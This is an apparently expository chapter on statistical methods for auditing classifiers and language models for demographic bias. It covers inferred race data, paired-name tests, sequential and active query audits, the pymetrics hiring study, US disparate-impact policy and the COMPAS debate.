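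Some of the methods estimated each group's share well even when they classified individuals poorly. Fabris and colleagues point out that this helps privacy, because such methods are harder to misuse for identifying a particular person's race or sex.

### Hidden skew in advertising

Outside researchers who study online advertising have even less information, because platforms report only totals. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann tried to correct for wrong guesses about group membership in this setting. "Bias" here means the platform's algorithm itself steers an ad toward or away from a racial group.

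A single ad can't establish that the platform's algorithm skews delivery by race, since the ad may reach fewer black users because they are online less at that hour or because other advertisers bid more to reach them. Auditors therefore run two ads at the same time, aimed at the same audience. Earlier researchers, for example, paired an ad for hip-hop with one for music in general. Those other factors should affect both ads alike, so a difference in the racial makeup of their recipients suggests that the algorithm caused it. The platform doesn't report recipients' race, but it does report their location, and an auditor can choose the audience so that race can be inferred from location.

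Comparing predicted-label rates between racial groups requires knowing the race of the people in the target audience. Some US states publish it in their voter records, but elsewhere an auditor has to infer it. The researchers tested the accuracy of BISG, which infers race from surname and address, on 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record, using a cut-off of 50%. Only 49.8% of the people it classified as black were black, and 14.4% of those it classified as white were black.

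They used these error rates to simulate ads. In their main example, the auditor targets 15,000 people from each group, and each ad reaches about 6.5% of them. The algorithm delivers the second ad evenly, but it shows the first to black users 13% less often than this and to everyone else 13% more often. The auditor compares the black share of each ad's recipients, using a one-sided test with a threshold of 1.64:

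| | Black share, ad 1 | Black share, ad 2 | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 43% | 50% | 4.07 |
| Inferred race | 48% | 50% | 1.39 |
| Inferred race, corrected | 28% | 33% | 3.73 |

The auditor misses the skew when race is inferred, because errors in the inference shrink the measured difference between groups. Half of the people inferred to be black are black, and 86% of those inferred to be white are not black, so the attenuation factor is 0.50 + 0.86 − 1, or about 0.35. The first ad's delivery rates differ by 1.7 points, but the measured difference is only 0.6 points.

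The correction uses the two totals that the platform reports for each ad. Let n be the number of people targeted in each inferred group, R the overall delivery rate, and S the skew, where 1 means no skew and 0.87 means that black users see the ad 13% less often. If a is the share of the inferred black group who are black, and c is the share of the inferred white group who are black, then

inferred black recipients = nR × [aS + (1 − a)(2 − S)]

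inferred white recipients = nR × [cS + (1 − c)(2 − S)]

The auditor knows everything except R and S and can solve for both. They show how many recipients of each inferred race were really black or white, and the auditor runs the usual test on these corrected counts. For the first ad, the correction turns 976 inferred black and 1,065 inferred white recipients into an estimated 544 black and 1,429 white ones. (The corrected shares are lower than the true-race shares because the audience contained fewer black people than the auditor intended.)

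The problem was worse with smaller audiences. With 10,000 people targeted in total, the uncorrected test missed skews with S between 0.73 and 0.91. With 60,000, it missed only those between 0.90 and 0.97. The corrected test detected the skews that the uncorrected one missed.

The correction estimates the size of the skew well, but the z of 3.73 is misleading because the test treats the corrected counts as observed counts and so ignores the noise that the correction adds. Imana and colleagues prove that an algorithm with no skew produces no expected difference between the ads, even when race is inferred. The uncorrected test is therefore already valid, and recalculating the same totals can't strengthen the evidence. In this example, an auditor who corrected both ads would wrongly find a significant skew against black users in about a quarter of audits of an unskewed algorithm, instead of the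 intended 5%. The simulations couldn't show this because they used expected numbers of recipients, without random variation. It is safer to report the corrected estimate with a suitably wide interval and to target more people. With a factor of 0.35, an auditor needs about eight times as many.

They also recommend a higher BISG cut-off where possible, because it reduces wrong guesses. This holds in their simulations, where the algorithm responds only to true race. But if a real algorithm responds to neighborhood instead, it may treat white people whom BISG misclassifies as black much as it treats their black neighbors. Inference error might then hide little of the skew or even exaggerate it, and a higher cut-off could make the estimate worse, as it did with the mortgages.

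### People who don't report their group

Asking people for their race or sex avoids wrong guesses, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Fabris and colleagues cite a study in which 28% of patients were uncomfortable telling a clerk their race, and black patients were less comfortable on average than white patients. People who expect rejection may also worry that their answer will count against them.

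If the decision to answer depends only on a person's group, each group's label rate among those who answer is still correct. The trouble starts when it is also related to the label. Suppose a share r₁ of a group's members with the label report their group, and a share r₀ of those without it. Then

observed odds of the label = true odds × r₁ / r₀

For example, suppose an employer selects half of the applicants in each of two groups. In the first group, 60% of both selected and rejected applicants report their race. In the second, 60% of selected applicants report it, but only 30% of rejected applicants do. Among applicants who report their race, the selection rate is 50% in the first group and 67% in the second, a gap of 17 points even though the employer selects both groups at the same rate.

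If r₁/r₀ is the same in both groups, the odds ratio is still correct, but the gap and the impact ratio are not. In the earlier hiring example, the true selection rates are 30% for men and 24% for women. If selected applicants of both sexes are twice as likely as rejected ones to report their sex, the observed rates are 46% and 39%. The gap grows from 6 points to 7, while the impact ratio improves from 0.80 to 0.84.

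When many people don't report their group, as is common among job applicants, the data may show very little about whether selection rates differ. Suppose 300 people from each of two racial groups report their race and the employer selects 120 from each, so the observed rates are equal. Another 400 applicants don't report their race, and the employer selects 100 of them. If those 100 all belong to the first group and the 300 rejected applicants all belong to the second, the true rates are 55% for the first group and 20% for the second. The records are equally consistent with the reverse.

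An auditor can compare the predicted-label rates of people who reported their group and people who didn't, because the organization knows its decision about everyone. A large difference suggests that the label is related to whether people answer, but a small one could hide opposite patterns in the two population groups. Asking people their group before the decision prevents the result from influencing who answers, but people who expect rejection may still leave the question blank.

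Inference can also help when group data are missing. Fabris and colleagues tested SLD on samples in which one group was over- or underrepresented among people with or without the label. On the Adult data, SLD's average error was 8 points, compared with 21 for the weighted estimator. On the other two datasets, SLD's average error was 16 to 17 points. SLD can correct for a group that answers less often, but only if the members who answer resemble those who don't. If black applicants in mostly white neighborhoods report their race more readily than other black applicants do, a model trained on the answers will learn the wrong link between address and race.

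## Experiments in which the auditor chooses the inputs

Many of the problems in the previous sections arise because the people a classifier labels differ in ways an outsider can't see. An auditor who can submit inputs avoids this by deciding what they contain. The auditor can send pairs of inputs that differ only in group, or send a large pool of realistic inputs and compare the groups' label rates, and these two designs detect different kinds of bias.

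### The paired-input test

In a paired-input test, the auditor sends the system two inputs that differ only in a marker of group membership, such as the name on a job application. "Bias" here means the marker changes the label. Both versions list the same schooling and experience, so the two groups of imaginary applicants are equally qualified, and a difference in base rates can't explain a gap in their predicted-label rates.

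Suppose the auditor sends n pairs. In b of them only the group A version gets the label, and in c of them only the group B version does. The other pairs add equally to both groups' rates, so

label-rate gap = (b − c) / n

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this design on language models, asking each model whether to invite an applicant to a phone interview. The answer from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was yes for only the white name in 953 of 24,024 pairs and for only the Black name in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favor of white names.

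If names made no difference, each of these 1,396 split pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test checks this with the statistic

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

which exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time if the marker has no effect. Here it is 186. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise, because differences between jobs and between résumés cancel out within each pair. The standard error of this gap is about 0.15 points. If the model had said yes to half of all applicants, two unrelated samples of the same size would have given a standard error three times as large.

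A classifier can show a marker effect while holding both groups to the same standard. Suppose that among loan applicants with identical files, 80% of group A and 76% of group B would repay. A lender that knew this and required everyone to have a 78% chance of repayment would approve the group A version of every such file and reject the group B version, so it would fail the paired-input test. Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), note that American employment law typically prohibits this kind of reasoning as well as prejudice.

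### What the test misses

A paired-input test can't detect bias that works through anything other than the marker. The Duke Power Company's diploma rule would have passed, because it rejected applicants without a diploma whatever their names were. The lender in the previous section that approved everyone in the richer neighborhood and nobody in the poorer one would also have passed, even though its approval rates differed by 40 points between population groups.

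Removing names from résumés doesn't remove other signals of group membership. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 language models on anonymized résumés that contained subtle sociocultural markers. The models tended to rank the eight groups in a similar order, with agreement between models ranging from 0.42 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

The size of the gap also depends on how strong the imaginary applicants are. Suppose a classifier takes 5 points off every group B applicant's score and accepts scores of 60 or more. If every test application would otherwise score 80, the auditor finds no gap. If the scores are spread evenly between 50 and 70, the penalty changes the result for a quarter of the pairs. An auditor should therefore include applications near the likely cut-off, and shouldn't assume that the gap among real applicants is the same size.

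### Testing 108 employers

Kline, Rose and Walters treated 108 large American employers as black boxes. They picked up to 125 entry-level openings at each employer, all in different counties, and tried to send four pairs of fictitious applications to every opening. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They assigned schools, work histories and other details at random, so the two applications in a pair differed in more than the name, but the two groups were equally strong on average.

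The researchers sent 83,643 applications. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjusting for small chance differences between the applications, the researchers found a gap of 2.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.17. The impact ratio was 0.92, which would pass the four-fifths rule, yet the experiment leaves little doubt that the names caused the gap.

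Each employer received at most about 1,000 applications, so its gap was much less certain. Scaling up the overall standard error gives a standard error of roughly 1.8 points for a typical employer, nearly as large as the average gap. Kline and colleagues separated real differences between employers from this noise by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the measured gaps, much as Lum's team did for label rates. They estimated each employer's sampling variance from the differences between its openings.

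This subtraction gives the same result as multiplying gaps from different openings at the same employer. Suppose an employer has two openings with gaps of 10 and 2 points. The average gap is 6, and its squared standard error is 16. The corrected square is 36 − 16 = 20, which is also 10 × 2. Luck at one opening is unrelated to luck at another, so it cancels out of these products on average, and what the openings have in common remains.

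The corrected standard deviation between employers was 1.9 points. The researchers also estimated it by multiplying gaps from different phases of the experiment, which gave 1.7 points, and gaps from different states, which gave 1.8 points. The differences between employers therefore persisted over time and across the country. They depended little on which outside company ran an employer's hiring website, which suggests that screening algorithms were not the main cause.

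The average gap between men and women was almost exactly zero, but the standard deviation between employers was 2.7 points. Some employers favored men and others favored women, so the gaps cancelled out when the employers were pooled.

The researchers estimated that the 20% of employers who discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. They identified 23 employers as discriminating against Black applicants while holding the false discovery rate to 5%, so they expected about one of the 23 to be a false alarm.

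### Do names signal class?

Names also carry information about social class. Parents' income and education vary from name to name, so employers might be reacting to an applicant's apparent background rather than to race.

Kline's team checked this by comparing names within each combination of race and sex. If class mattered much, some Black women's names, for example, should have had higher contact rates than others. The differences between first names could easily have arisen by chance (the p-values were at least 0.24), as could those between last names within each race. In *A Discrimination Report Card* (2023), the same economists found that the contact rates of first names clustered around two values. When they sorted the names into two grades by contact rate alone, the grades closely matched race but not sex.

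This is good evidence that class differences *among* Black names, or among white names, had little effect. It doesn't rule out that employers associate every distinctively Black name with a poorer family. But an employer who does that still treats applicants worse for having Black names, which is what the experiment measures. The objection matters more for understanding why employers discriminate than for establishing whether they do.

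An auditor can test a language model directly by stating the applicant's race, adding details about class, or trying other cues. The choice of cue can change the result. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that cues for the same group were not interchangeable.

### Paired inputs for language models

Gao, Jiang and Yan ran their hiring test on 14 models, using 6,006 real job postings and four pairs of applicants for each. Only GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, favored white names. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favored Black names and four showed no significant gap. The largest gap was 3.0 points, for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In a test for sex bias, GPT-3.5 Turbo favored men and most later models favored women.

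In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested teams of models on emergency care. For each of 120 real hospital cases, they wrote versions that differed only in the patient's race. Five copies of the same model first assessed the case separately, then discussed it for two rounds. A final step combined their answers into one decision, which included a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The researchers tried five models and four ways of arranging the discussion, and ran each of the 20 combinations three times.

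In 57 of the 60 runs, the average decision was more urgent for the Black version than for the white one. In the other three, the difference was exactly zero. The average gap for each combination was small, between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level. A gap of 0.05 would result if race moved one patient in 20 by one level.

The 60 runs all used the same 120 cases and five models, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent experiments, and the study reports no significance tests. Still, such a consistent direction is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers consider the pattern harmful, even though it gives Black patients faster care, because urgency should depend on the patient's needs.

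Wang and colleagues also removed every mention of race from the information given to the final step. The gap barely changed, because race had already influenced the triage levels that the models passed on. In another set of runs, two of the models explained their answers. The team's decision differed between the two versions in 62 of 720 comparisons, but none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race. An auditor who read only the explanations would have missed the effect.

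Two other recent audits found no reliable differences. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) sent five current models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage, signaling race and sex only through names. None of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple tests. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models on pain treatment, using both names and explicit labels. None of the 1,386 comparisons in its larger study was significant after correction.

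These results are compatible with the others, since the tasks, models and cues were different, and some of the null results were imprecise. In their smaller study, for example, Young and Matthews could not rule out differences of about 20 points in decisions about strong opioids. Auditors can test how much an audit could miss by adding a known bias to the answers and checking whether the analysis finds it. When Vohra and Ravikiran moved one group by 0.5 places in the triage rankings, they recovered a difference of 0.48, but they could not reliably distinguish shifts of 0.05 or 0.1 from zero.

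*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) compared ten bias tests on ten leading models. The tests detected bias but mostly differed on which models were more biased, so a single test is a poor basis for ranking them.

### Mistakes in the design

Small design choices can create or hide a gap. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank several candidates, being listed first raised a candidate's rank by about 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any demographic difference they measured. An auditor who always listed the white applicant first could mistake this effect for racial bias, so the order has to be random or balanced.

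Showing a model both versions side by side is also a poor test, and the auditor learns more by sending each version separately. The models in that study gave a tie for every set of otherwise identical applications, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a detail such as a hobby. When asked the purpose of such a request, they usually answered that it was a test of fairness.

The content has to match across groups in every part of the analysis. In one of the same study's checks, different wording seemed to reverse a racial difference, but the Black and white names in that subset were attached to different applications. Once the researchers corrected for this, the effect of wording shrank from −0.32 rating points to −0.01.

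Using only one name per group is risky because the model may be reacting to that name rather than to the group. Young and Matthews recommend using several names and measuring how often the model changes its answer when the input stays the same. They cite earlier work on medical decisions in which the answer changed in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeated requests, depending on the model.

*Instability Floors* (2026) uses this rate as a baseline for paired-input tests. If a model says yes to one version with probability p and to the other with probability q, the chance that two independent answers differ is

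p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

The corresponding baseline is the average of 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), the chances that two answers to the same version differ. Subtracting this baseline from the flip rate between versions leaves (p − q)². If the chance of a yes is 60% for one version (p) and 50% for the other (q), the two versions get different answers 50% of the time, and identical inputs get different answers 49% of the time. The marker adds only 1 point to the flip rate, although it changes the chance of a yes by 10 points.

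A flip rate close to the baseline is therefore not evidence that the marker has no effect. An auditor should look at the direction of the flips. In 1,000 such pairs, about 300 would favor the first version and 200 the second, which makes the 10-point gap clear.

### Querying with a pool of inputs

In the rest of this section, "bias" means a failure of demographic parity unless otherwise stated. To estimate how the system's label rates differ between groups in practice, an auditor needs to run it on a pool of realistic inputs whose groups are known and measure the gap. The auditor may allow a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and call the system compliant if the gap is no larger. Unlike a paired-input test, this method also counts both differences that come through proxies and real differences between the groups' inputs.

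The pool has to resemble the people the system serves. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) split a collection of online comments among 20 simulated auditors. Each auditor estimated how much more often a language model flagged comments about one group as toxic than comments about another. When the auditors' pools were similar, the middle 90% of their estimates spanned 14 points. When the pools were very different, the range was 181 points, and many auditors got the direction wrong. Adding up all the auditors' counts before calculating the gap fixes this if the combined pool is representative, but averaging the 20 estimates does not.

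### Stopping early

Queries can be slow or expensive, so an auditor may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But running the usual z-test at ten equally spaced points and stopping at the first significant result raises the chance of a false alarm from 5% to about 19%, and more checks raise it further.

Sequential tests solve this problem, and the simplest kind works like a bet. Suppose a company says its system labels 30% of people, and the auditor suspects 50%. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1. After each answer, the auditor multiplies the money by the probability of that answer at a 50% rate, divided by its probability at a 30% rate. A label multiplies the money by 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67, and no label multiplies it by 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71.

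If the company is right, the average multiplier is 0.3 × 1.67 + 0.7 × 0.71 = 1, so the auditor breaks even on average. The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20. The auditor can check after every answer and stop at $20, and the chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5%.

Testing demographic parity is harder because many pairs of label rates are within the tolerance and many are outside it. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, deal with this by using the best-fitting pair of each kind. With a tolerance of 5 points, their procedure works as follows:

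1. Shuffle the pool and set a maximum number of queries, here 4,000.
2. Send the next input and record its group and label.
3. Among all pairs of label rates more than 5 points apart, find the one that makes the answers so far most probable. Do the same for pairs at most 5 points apart.
4. Divide the first probability by the second.
5. If the result is at least 16, stop and report a violation. If it is at most 0.21, stop and report compliance. Otherwise, go back to step 2.
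6. If the queries run out first, report that the audit is inconclusive.

Suppose the auditor has sent 100 inputs from each group, and the system has given the label to 40 from one and 20 from the other. The best-fitting rates outside the tolerance are 40% and 20%, and the best-fitting rates within it are about 32% and 27%. The system's answers are about 15 times as probable under the first pair of rates as under the second. That ratio is not high enough to stop, so the auditor has to continue, though probably not for long.

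The researchers tested this on classifiers that predict income, comparing men and women. Two classifiers trained on the Adult data had gaps of about 17 points. The procedure detected the violation in all 20 runs for each, after an average of 191 queries for one and 215 for the other, instead of 4,000. On newer census data, the gaps were about 9 points, much closer to the tolerance. The procedure used an average of 2,349 and 2,412 queries there, and 25% to 30% of runs were inconclusive. A test that used all 4,000 queries got the right answer in at least 95% of runs.

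Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim an exact limit on false alarms. The cut-offs of 16 and 0.21 come from the theory of simple bets, which requires each bet to be set before its outcome is known, but step 3 chooses the rates after seeing the answers. Their reported tests of demographic parity couldn't reveal false alarms, because every classifier tested violated the tolerance. In a similar test of true positive rates, the procedure wrongly flagged one compliant classifier in two of 20 runs.

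An auditor can restore the guarantee for independent queries by changing how the first probability is calculated. Before each query, the auditor estimates the label rates from earlier answers only and uses them to assign a probability to each possible next answer. The auditor then multiplies the probabilities assigned to the actual answers, uses the product as the first probability in step 4, and reports a violation only when the ratio reaches 20. This usually takes more queries. Whatever the stopping rule, an audit that ends early because the gap looks large tends to overstate the gap.

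### Choosing the most useful queries

An auditor running a sequential test can still query inputs whose labels are easy to guess. In active selection, the auditor chooses each query based on the answers so far. Suppose the auditor knows that a system gives the positive label only to people above some cut-off on a known score, but doesn't know the cut-off. With 10,000 inputs sorted by score, the auditor can query the middle one, discard the half whose labels are now known, and repeat. After 14 queries, the auditor knows all 10,000 labels and can calculate the gap exactly.

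In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) developed BAFA, a method for auditing systems that give numerical scores. It measures a different kind of bias, the gap between groups in how well the system ranks people. Ranking quality for each group is the chance that the system scores a random real positive above a random real negative, so the auditor needs to know the true labels.

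BAFA starts with the system's scores for a small set of inputs. It then trains two imitation models to match these scores closely, one with the largest possible gap between groups and the other with the smallest. The auditor queries the inputs on which the two models disagree most and retrains both models with the new scores. As more scores come in, the models have less room to differ, and the range between their gaps shrinks. When the range is narrow enough, the auditor reports its midpoint.

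| Data and target error | BAFA | Random sampling within groups |
|---|---|---|
| Online comments, 0.02 | 144 queries | 5,956 queries |
| Online comments, 0.05 | 80 queries | 452 queries |
| Professional biographies, 0.02 | 340 queries | 1,748 queries |
| Professional biographies, 0.05 | 148 queries | 212 queries |

The largest reduction in queries, 41-fold, came from a system that the researchers had deliberately made very biased. For the biographies, they tested OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4.1 mini and cut the number of queries by about four-fifths at the stricter target and by less than a third at the looser one.

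The table counts the queries needed before the average error over 20 runs fell below the target. Hartmann and colleagues could measure this error because they knew the true gap. A real auditor has to rely on the range between the two imitation models' gaps, which may exclude the true gap if neither model can imitate the system well.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) applies active selection to demographic parity with any number of groups. The method learns how the system's labels differ between groups without reconstructing the whole system. This could make companies more willing to allow audits, since an auditor who can reconstruct a system can also copy it.

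With any active method, the auditor can't simply compare label rates among the chosen inputs. Those inputs are unusual by design, so the estimate has to account for how the auditor chose them.

### What the verdict covers

An audit's verdict applies only to the pool of inputs tested. If a lender approves everyone above a certain income, a pool in which men and women have the same incomes will show no gap in approval rates, even if the men and women who actually apply have very different incomes. A larger pool makes the estimate more precise for similar inputs, but doesn't make it valid for people unlike those in the pool. The system must also give the auditor the same answers it gives the public.

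The result also applies only to the system as it was during the audit. For three OpenAI models, Gao's team found a gap of 2.1 points in favor of white names (GPT-3.5 Turbo), a gap of 0.6 points in favor of Black names (GPT-4o mini), and no significant gap (GPT-5.4 mini). An audit of one model would have provided little information about the next.

In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) study how an owner could update a system without making the audit obsolete. An earlier proposal required the new version to give the same answers to the audit queries, but with enough well-chosen queries, this requirement prevents the owner from changing much.

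Demographic parity allows more updates because it depends only on the share of each group that gets the label. If a lender approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, a new version could approve different people in both groups and still have a gap of 10 percentage points. In Ajarra and Basu's method, the owner lists the models it might switch to, and the auditor uses the original model's answers to find which of them would keep the gap about the same. They prove that this works for any finite set of candidate models, but not for every infinite set.

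Preserving the gap is useful only if the original gap was acceptable, and error rates can change a lot even when label rates stay the same after the update. Preserving the gap also requires the owner's cooperation. An outsider can send the same pool to the new version and count the labels that changed. If 30 of 1,000 people in group A gain the label and 10 lose it, while 10 of 1,000 in group B gain it and 30 lose it, the gap has moved by 4 percentage points in favor of group A.

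## What has been found in deployed systems

Outsiders rarely see the labels that a deployed classifier gives to real people. In the best-documented cases, they had both the labels and extra information, such as the job each person applied for, later arrests, or the text that the classifier had judged. What they could prove about bias depended mostly on that extra information.

### Four million job applications

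"Bias" here means a failure of demographic parity, judged by the four-fifths rule.

The company pymetrics screened job applicants for large employers using short online games instead of résumés. Applicants played 12 or 16 games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each role, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 of the employer's current staff from that of random people in the pymetrics database. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got the label "recommend". The rest got "do not recommend", and the employer usually didn't look at them again.

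For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

Across all positions, the classifiers recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above four-fifths. But the American guidelines concern one employer's selection for one job, so the researchers also tested each position separately. A position failed for a group if the group's rate was below four-fifths of the most recommended group's rate and z was at least 1.96. Their main results also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests.

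| Applicants | Pooled rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Failed | Failed after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

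The researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race, so the 10.6% is 82 of the 772 positions tested for Black applicants, not of all 1,746.

In those 82 positions, the classifiers recommended Black applicants less often than the most favored group by an average of 29 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points in the pooled figures. Black candidates sent 39,986 applications to these positions, and the researchers calculate that the classifiers would have recommended 11,513 more of them if they had recommended Black applicants as often as the most favored group.

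Chance is a poor explanation for the gaps affecting Black applicants. Comparing each group with whichever group did best exaggerates gaps somewhat, especially when groups are small. But the Hispanic group was about as small as the Black group, and under the same procedure only six positions failed for Hispanic applicants after correction.

The 25.9% does not, however, show that Black candidates tended to apply to the positions with the widest gaps. The 82 positions averaged 488 applications from Black candidates, while the other 690 averaged at most 166. A gap is easier to establish in a position with more applications, so large positions are more likely to fail the test even if their gaps are typical. Some of the smaller positions that passed may have had gaps just as wide.

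The results for sex were much less striking. After correction, 1.75% of positions failed for women and 0.1% for men.

### Why the company's own checks missed this

A few years earlier, researchers at pymetrics had published a reassuring analysis, which Bommasani and colleagues criticize for reporting only aggregate results. Across 60 jobs, the average impact ratio for Black applicants compared with white applicants was 0.93, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between jobs. If the ratios followed a bell curve, about one job in ten would have had a ratio below 0.8. Some of the variation between jobs is sampling noise, but the company's own figures were already a reason to examine jobs individually.

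The company also adjusted its classifiers to prevent this kind of result. pymetrics (2023) says it removes bias from every algorithm before use and checks again afterward because the applicants can change the outcome. Differences between applicants and the test pool are a plausible reason for the failures, since a classifier can pass the four-fifths rule on one group and fail it on the other.

One way to separate a classifier's effect from the effect of who applied is to run the same people through every classifier. Bommasani's team had pymetrics do this for 939 randomly chosen applicants and 495 models, but for a different purpose. A random sample of that size would include only about 34 people who had reported being Black, too few to measure racial gaps. A larger sample, balanced by race, could have shown which models produced a gap even when all of them scored the same applicants.

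### Missing race data

About 60% of the applicants had no race on record. The researchers expect their results to be too low because of this, since they could not count affected people who did not report their race or test positions where few people reported it.

That is probably right about the number of people affected, but the measured gaps could still be too wide or too narrow if people's willingness to report their race was related to their results. The problem may be smaller than it appears from the 60%, because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask, and leaving out the employers that refused doesn't distort the rates at the others. In the company's earlier sample of 60 jobs, 85% of candidates answered the survey on average.

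The racial categories are also American, but only about 35% of the applicants whose country is known were in the United States. Although the results show how often the classifiers would fail an American standard, they don't show how many employers broke American law.

### What the study can't show

Bommasani and colleagues had no data on job performance, so they can't say whether the classifiers rejected good Black candidates more often than good white ones, which would violate equalized odds, or whether the classifiers applied a double standard. They also can't say whether another procedure would have served the employers as well with smaller gaps between groups.

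This gap in the evidence is serious because the classifiers learned to recognize people who play like current employees, which is only a stand-in for being good at the job. If an employer's staff were mostly white because of past hiring, a classifier could learn habits of play that are more common among white people and have nothing to do with the work. The traits may also matter for the job, and the label rates are consistent with either explanation.

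Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the same researchers, says that such tools increase racial bias, but the study doesn't compare them with how the same employers would have hired without them. The summary also says that 26% of Black applicants applied to a failing position. The correct figure is 31%, and 26% is the share of their applications that went to such positions.

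### The same people rejected everywhere

The study followed people across employers, so it could check whether the same individuals kept getting rejected, which group rates don't show. Among those who applied to four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were recommended for none, whereas independent decisions would have left almost nobody in that position.

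Some of these repeated rejections occurred because the company reused each person's gameplay for 330 days, so one poor session could count against an applicant at several employers. At least 42 models also served more than one employer, so an applicant whose gameplay led to a rejection by one of these models was certain to be rejected again if the same model assessed that gameplay for another employer.

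The researchers attribute the clustering of rejections to the employers' shared dependence on one vendor. They support this with data from Kline, Rose and Walters's experiment on 108 employers, where the number of fictitious applicants rejected everywhere matched what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experiment assigned schools and work histories at random, so its applicants were about equally good and employers had little reason to agree on who was worse. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers with no shared vendor would tend to reject the same weak candidates. The data show that rejections cluster, but not how much of the clustering comes from sharing a vendor.

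### How American rules use label rates

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent audit of the tools' impact ratios, but it sets no minimum ratio. The law was still in force when Bommasani and colleagues published their study in June 2026. They cite research that found it had little effect, partly because employers can decide for themselves whether it covers them.

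The audits it requires can also miss the problem the study found. The city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to merge all of the data. An audit of pymetrics that did the same would have reported a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and nothing about the 82 positions. The researchers recommend that auditors calculate the ratios for each position.

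Federal policy has been moving away from using label rates. President Trump's 2025 Executive Order 14281 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning unequal results without proof of intent. After the Office of Legal Counsel called the EEOC's hiring guidelines unconstitutional, the federal personnel office dropped them from its rules on July 31, 2026. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, according to the law firm NT Lakis. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported that the department made a similar change for schools that month and no longer treats unequal harm as discrimination unless it is intentional.

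According to the latest account, from the National Law Review, the EEOC had not yet issued its final rule rescinding the guidelines. Rescinding them wouldn't repeal the ban on disparate impact in hiring, because Congress wrote the ban into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

The legal dispute is partly about who must supply the evidence missing from the pymetrics study. Under the guidelines, an employer must supply it if its procedure fails the four-fifths rule, whereas the Justice Department's lawyers would presume that the procedure is related to the job. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, former leaders of the civil rights agencies replied that the Supreme Court has long treated the ban on disparate impact as enforceable, and that the department relied heavily on an opinion by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. If the department's view prevails, an unequal label rate will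 seldom be enough to require an employer to produce performance data.

### COMPAS and two kinds of accuracy

The best-known dispute over a deployed classifier began ten years earlier, and the outcomes in that case were known. One side used "bias" to mean that error rates differed between groups, while the other used it to mean that the same score corresponded to different outcome rates in different groups.

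COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. For *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation for the news organization ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged black defendants as likely to reoffend almost twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated white defendants low-risk more often than black defendants.

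Northpointe replied that a high score meant about the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of the black and white defendants who received one went on to reoffend. Both claims can be true. Let v be the share of flagged people who reoffend. With base rate b, true positive rate t and false positive rate f, the flagged people are b × t true positives and (1 − b) × f false ones, as shares of the group. So

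v = bt / ( bt + (1 − b)f )

and solving for f gives

f = t × b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v

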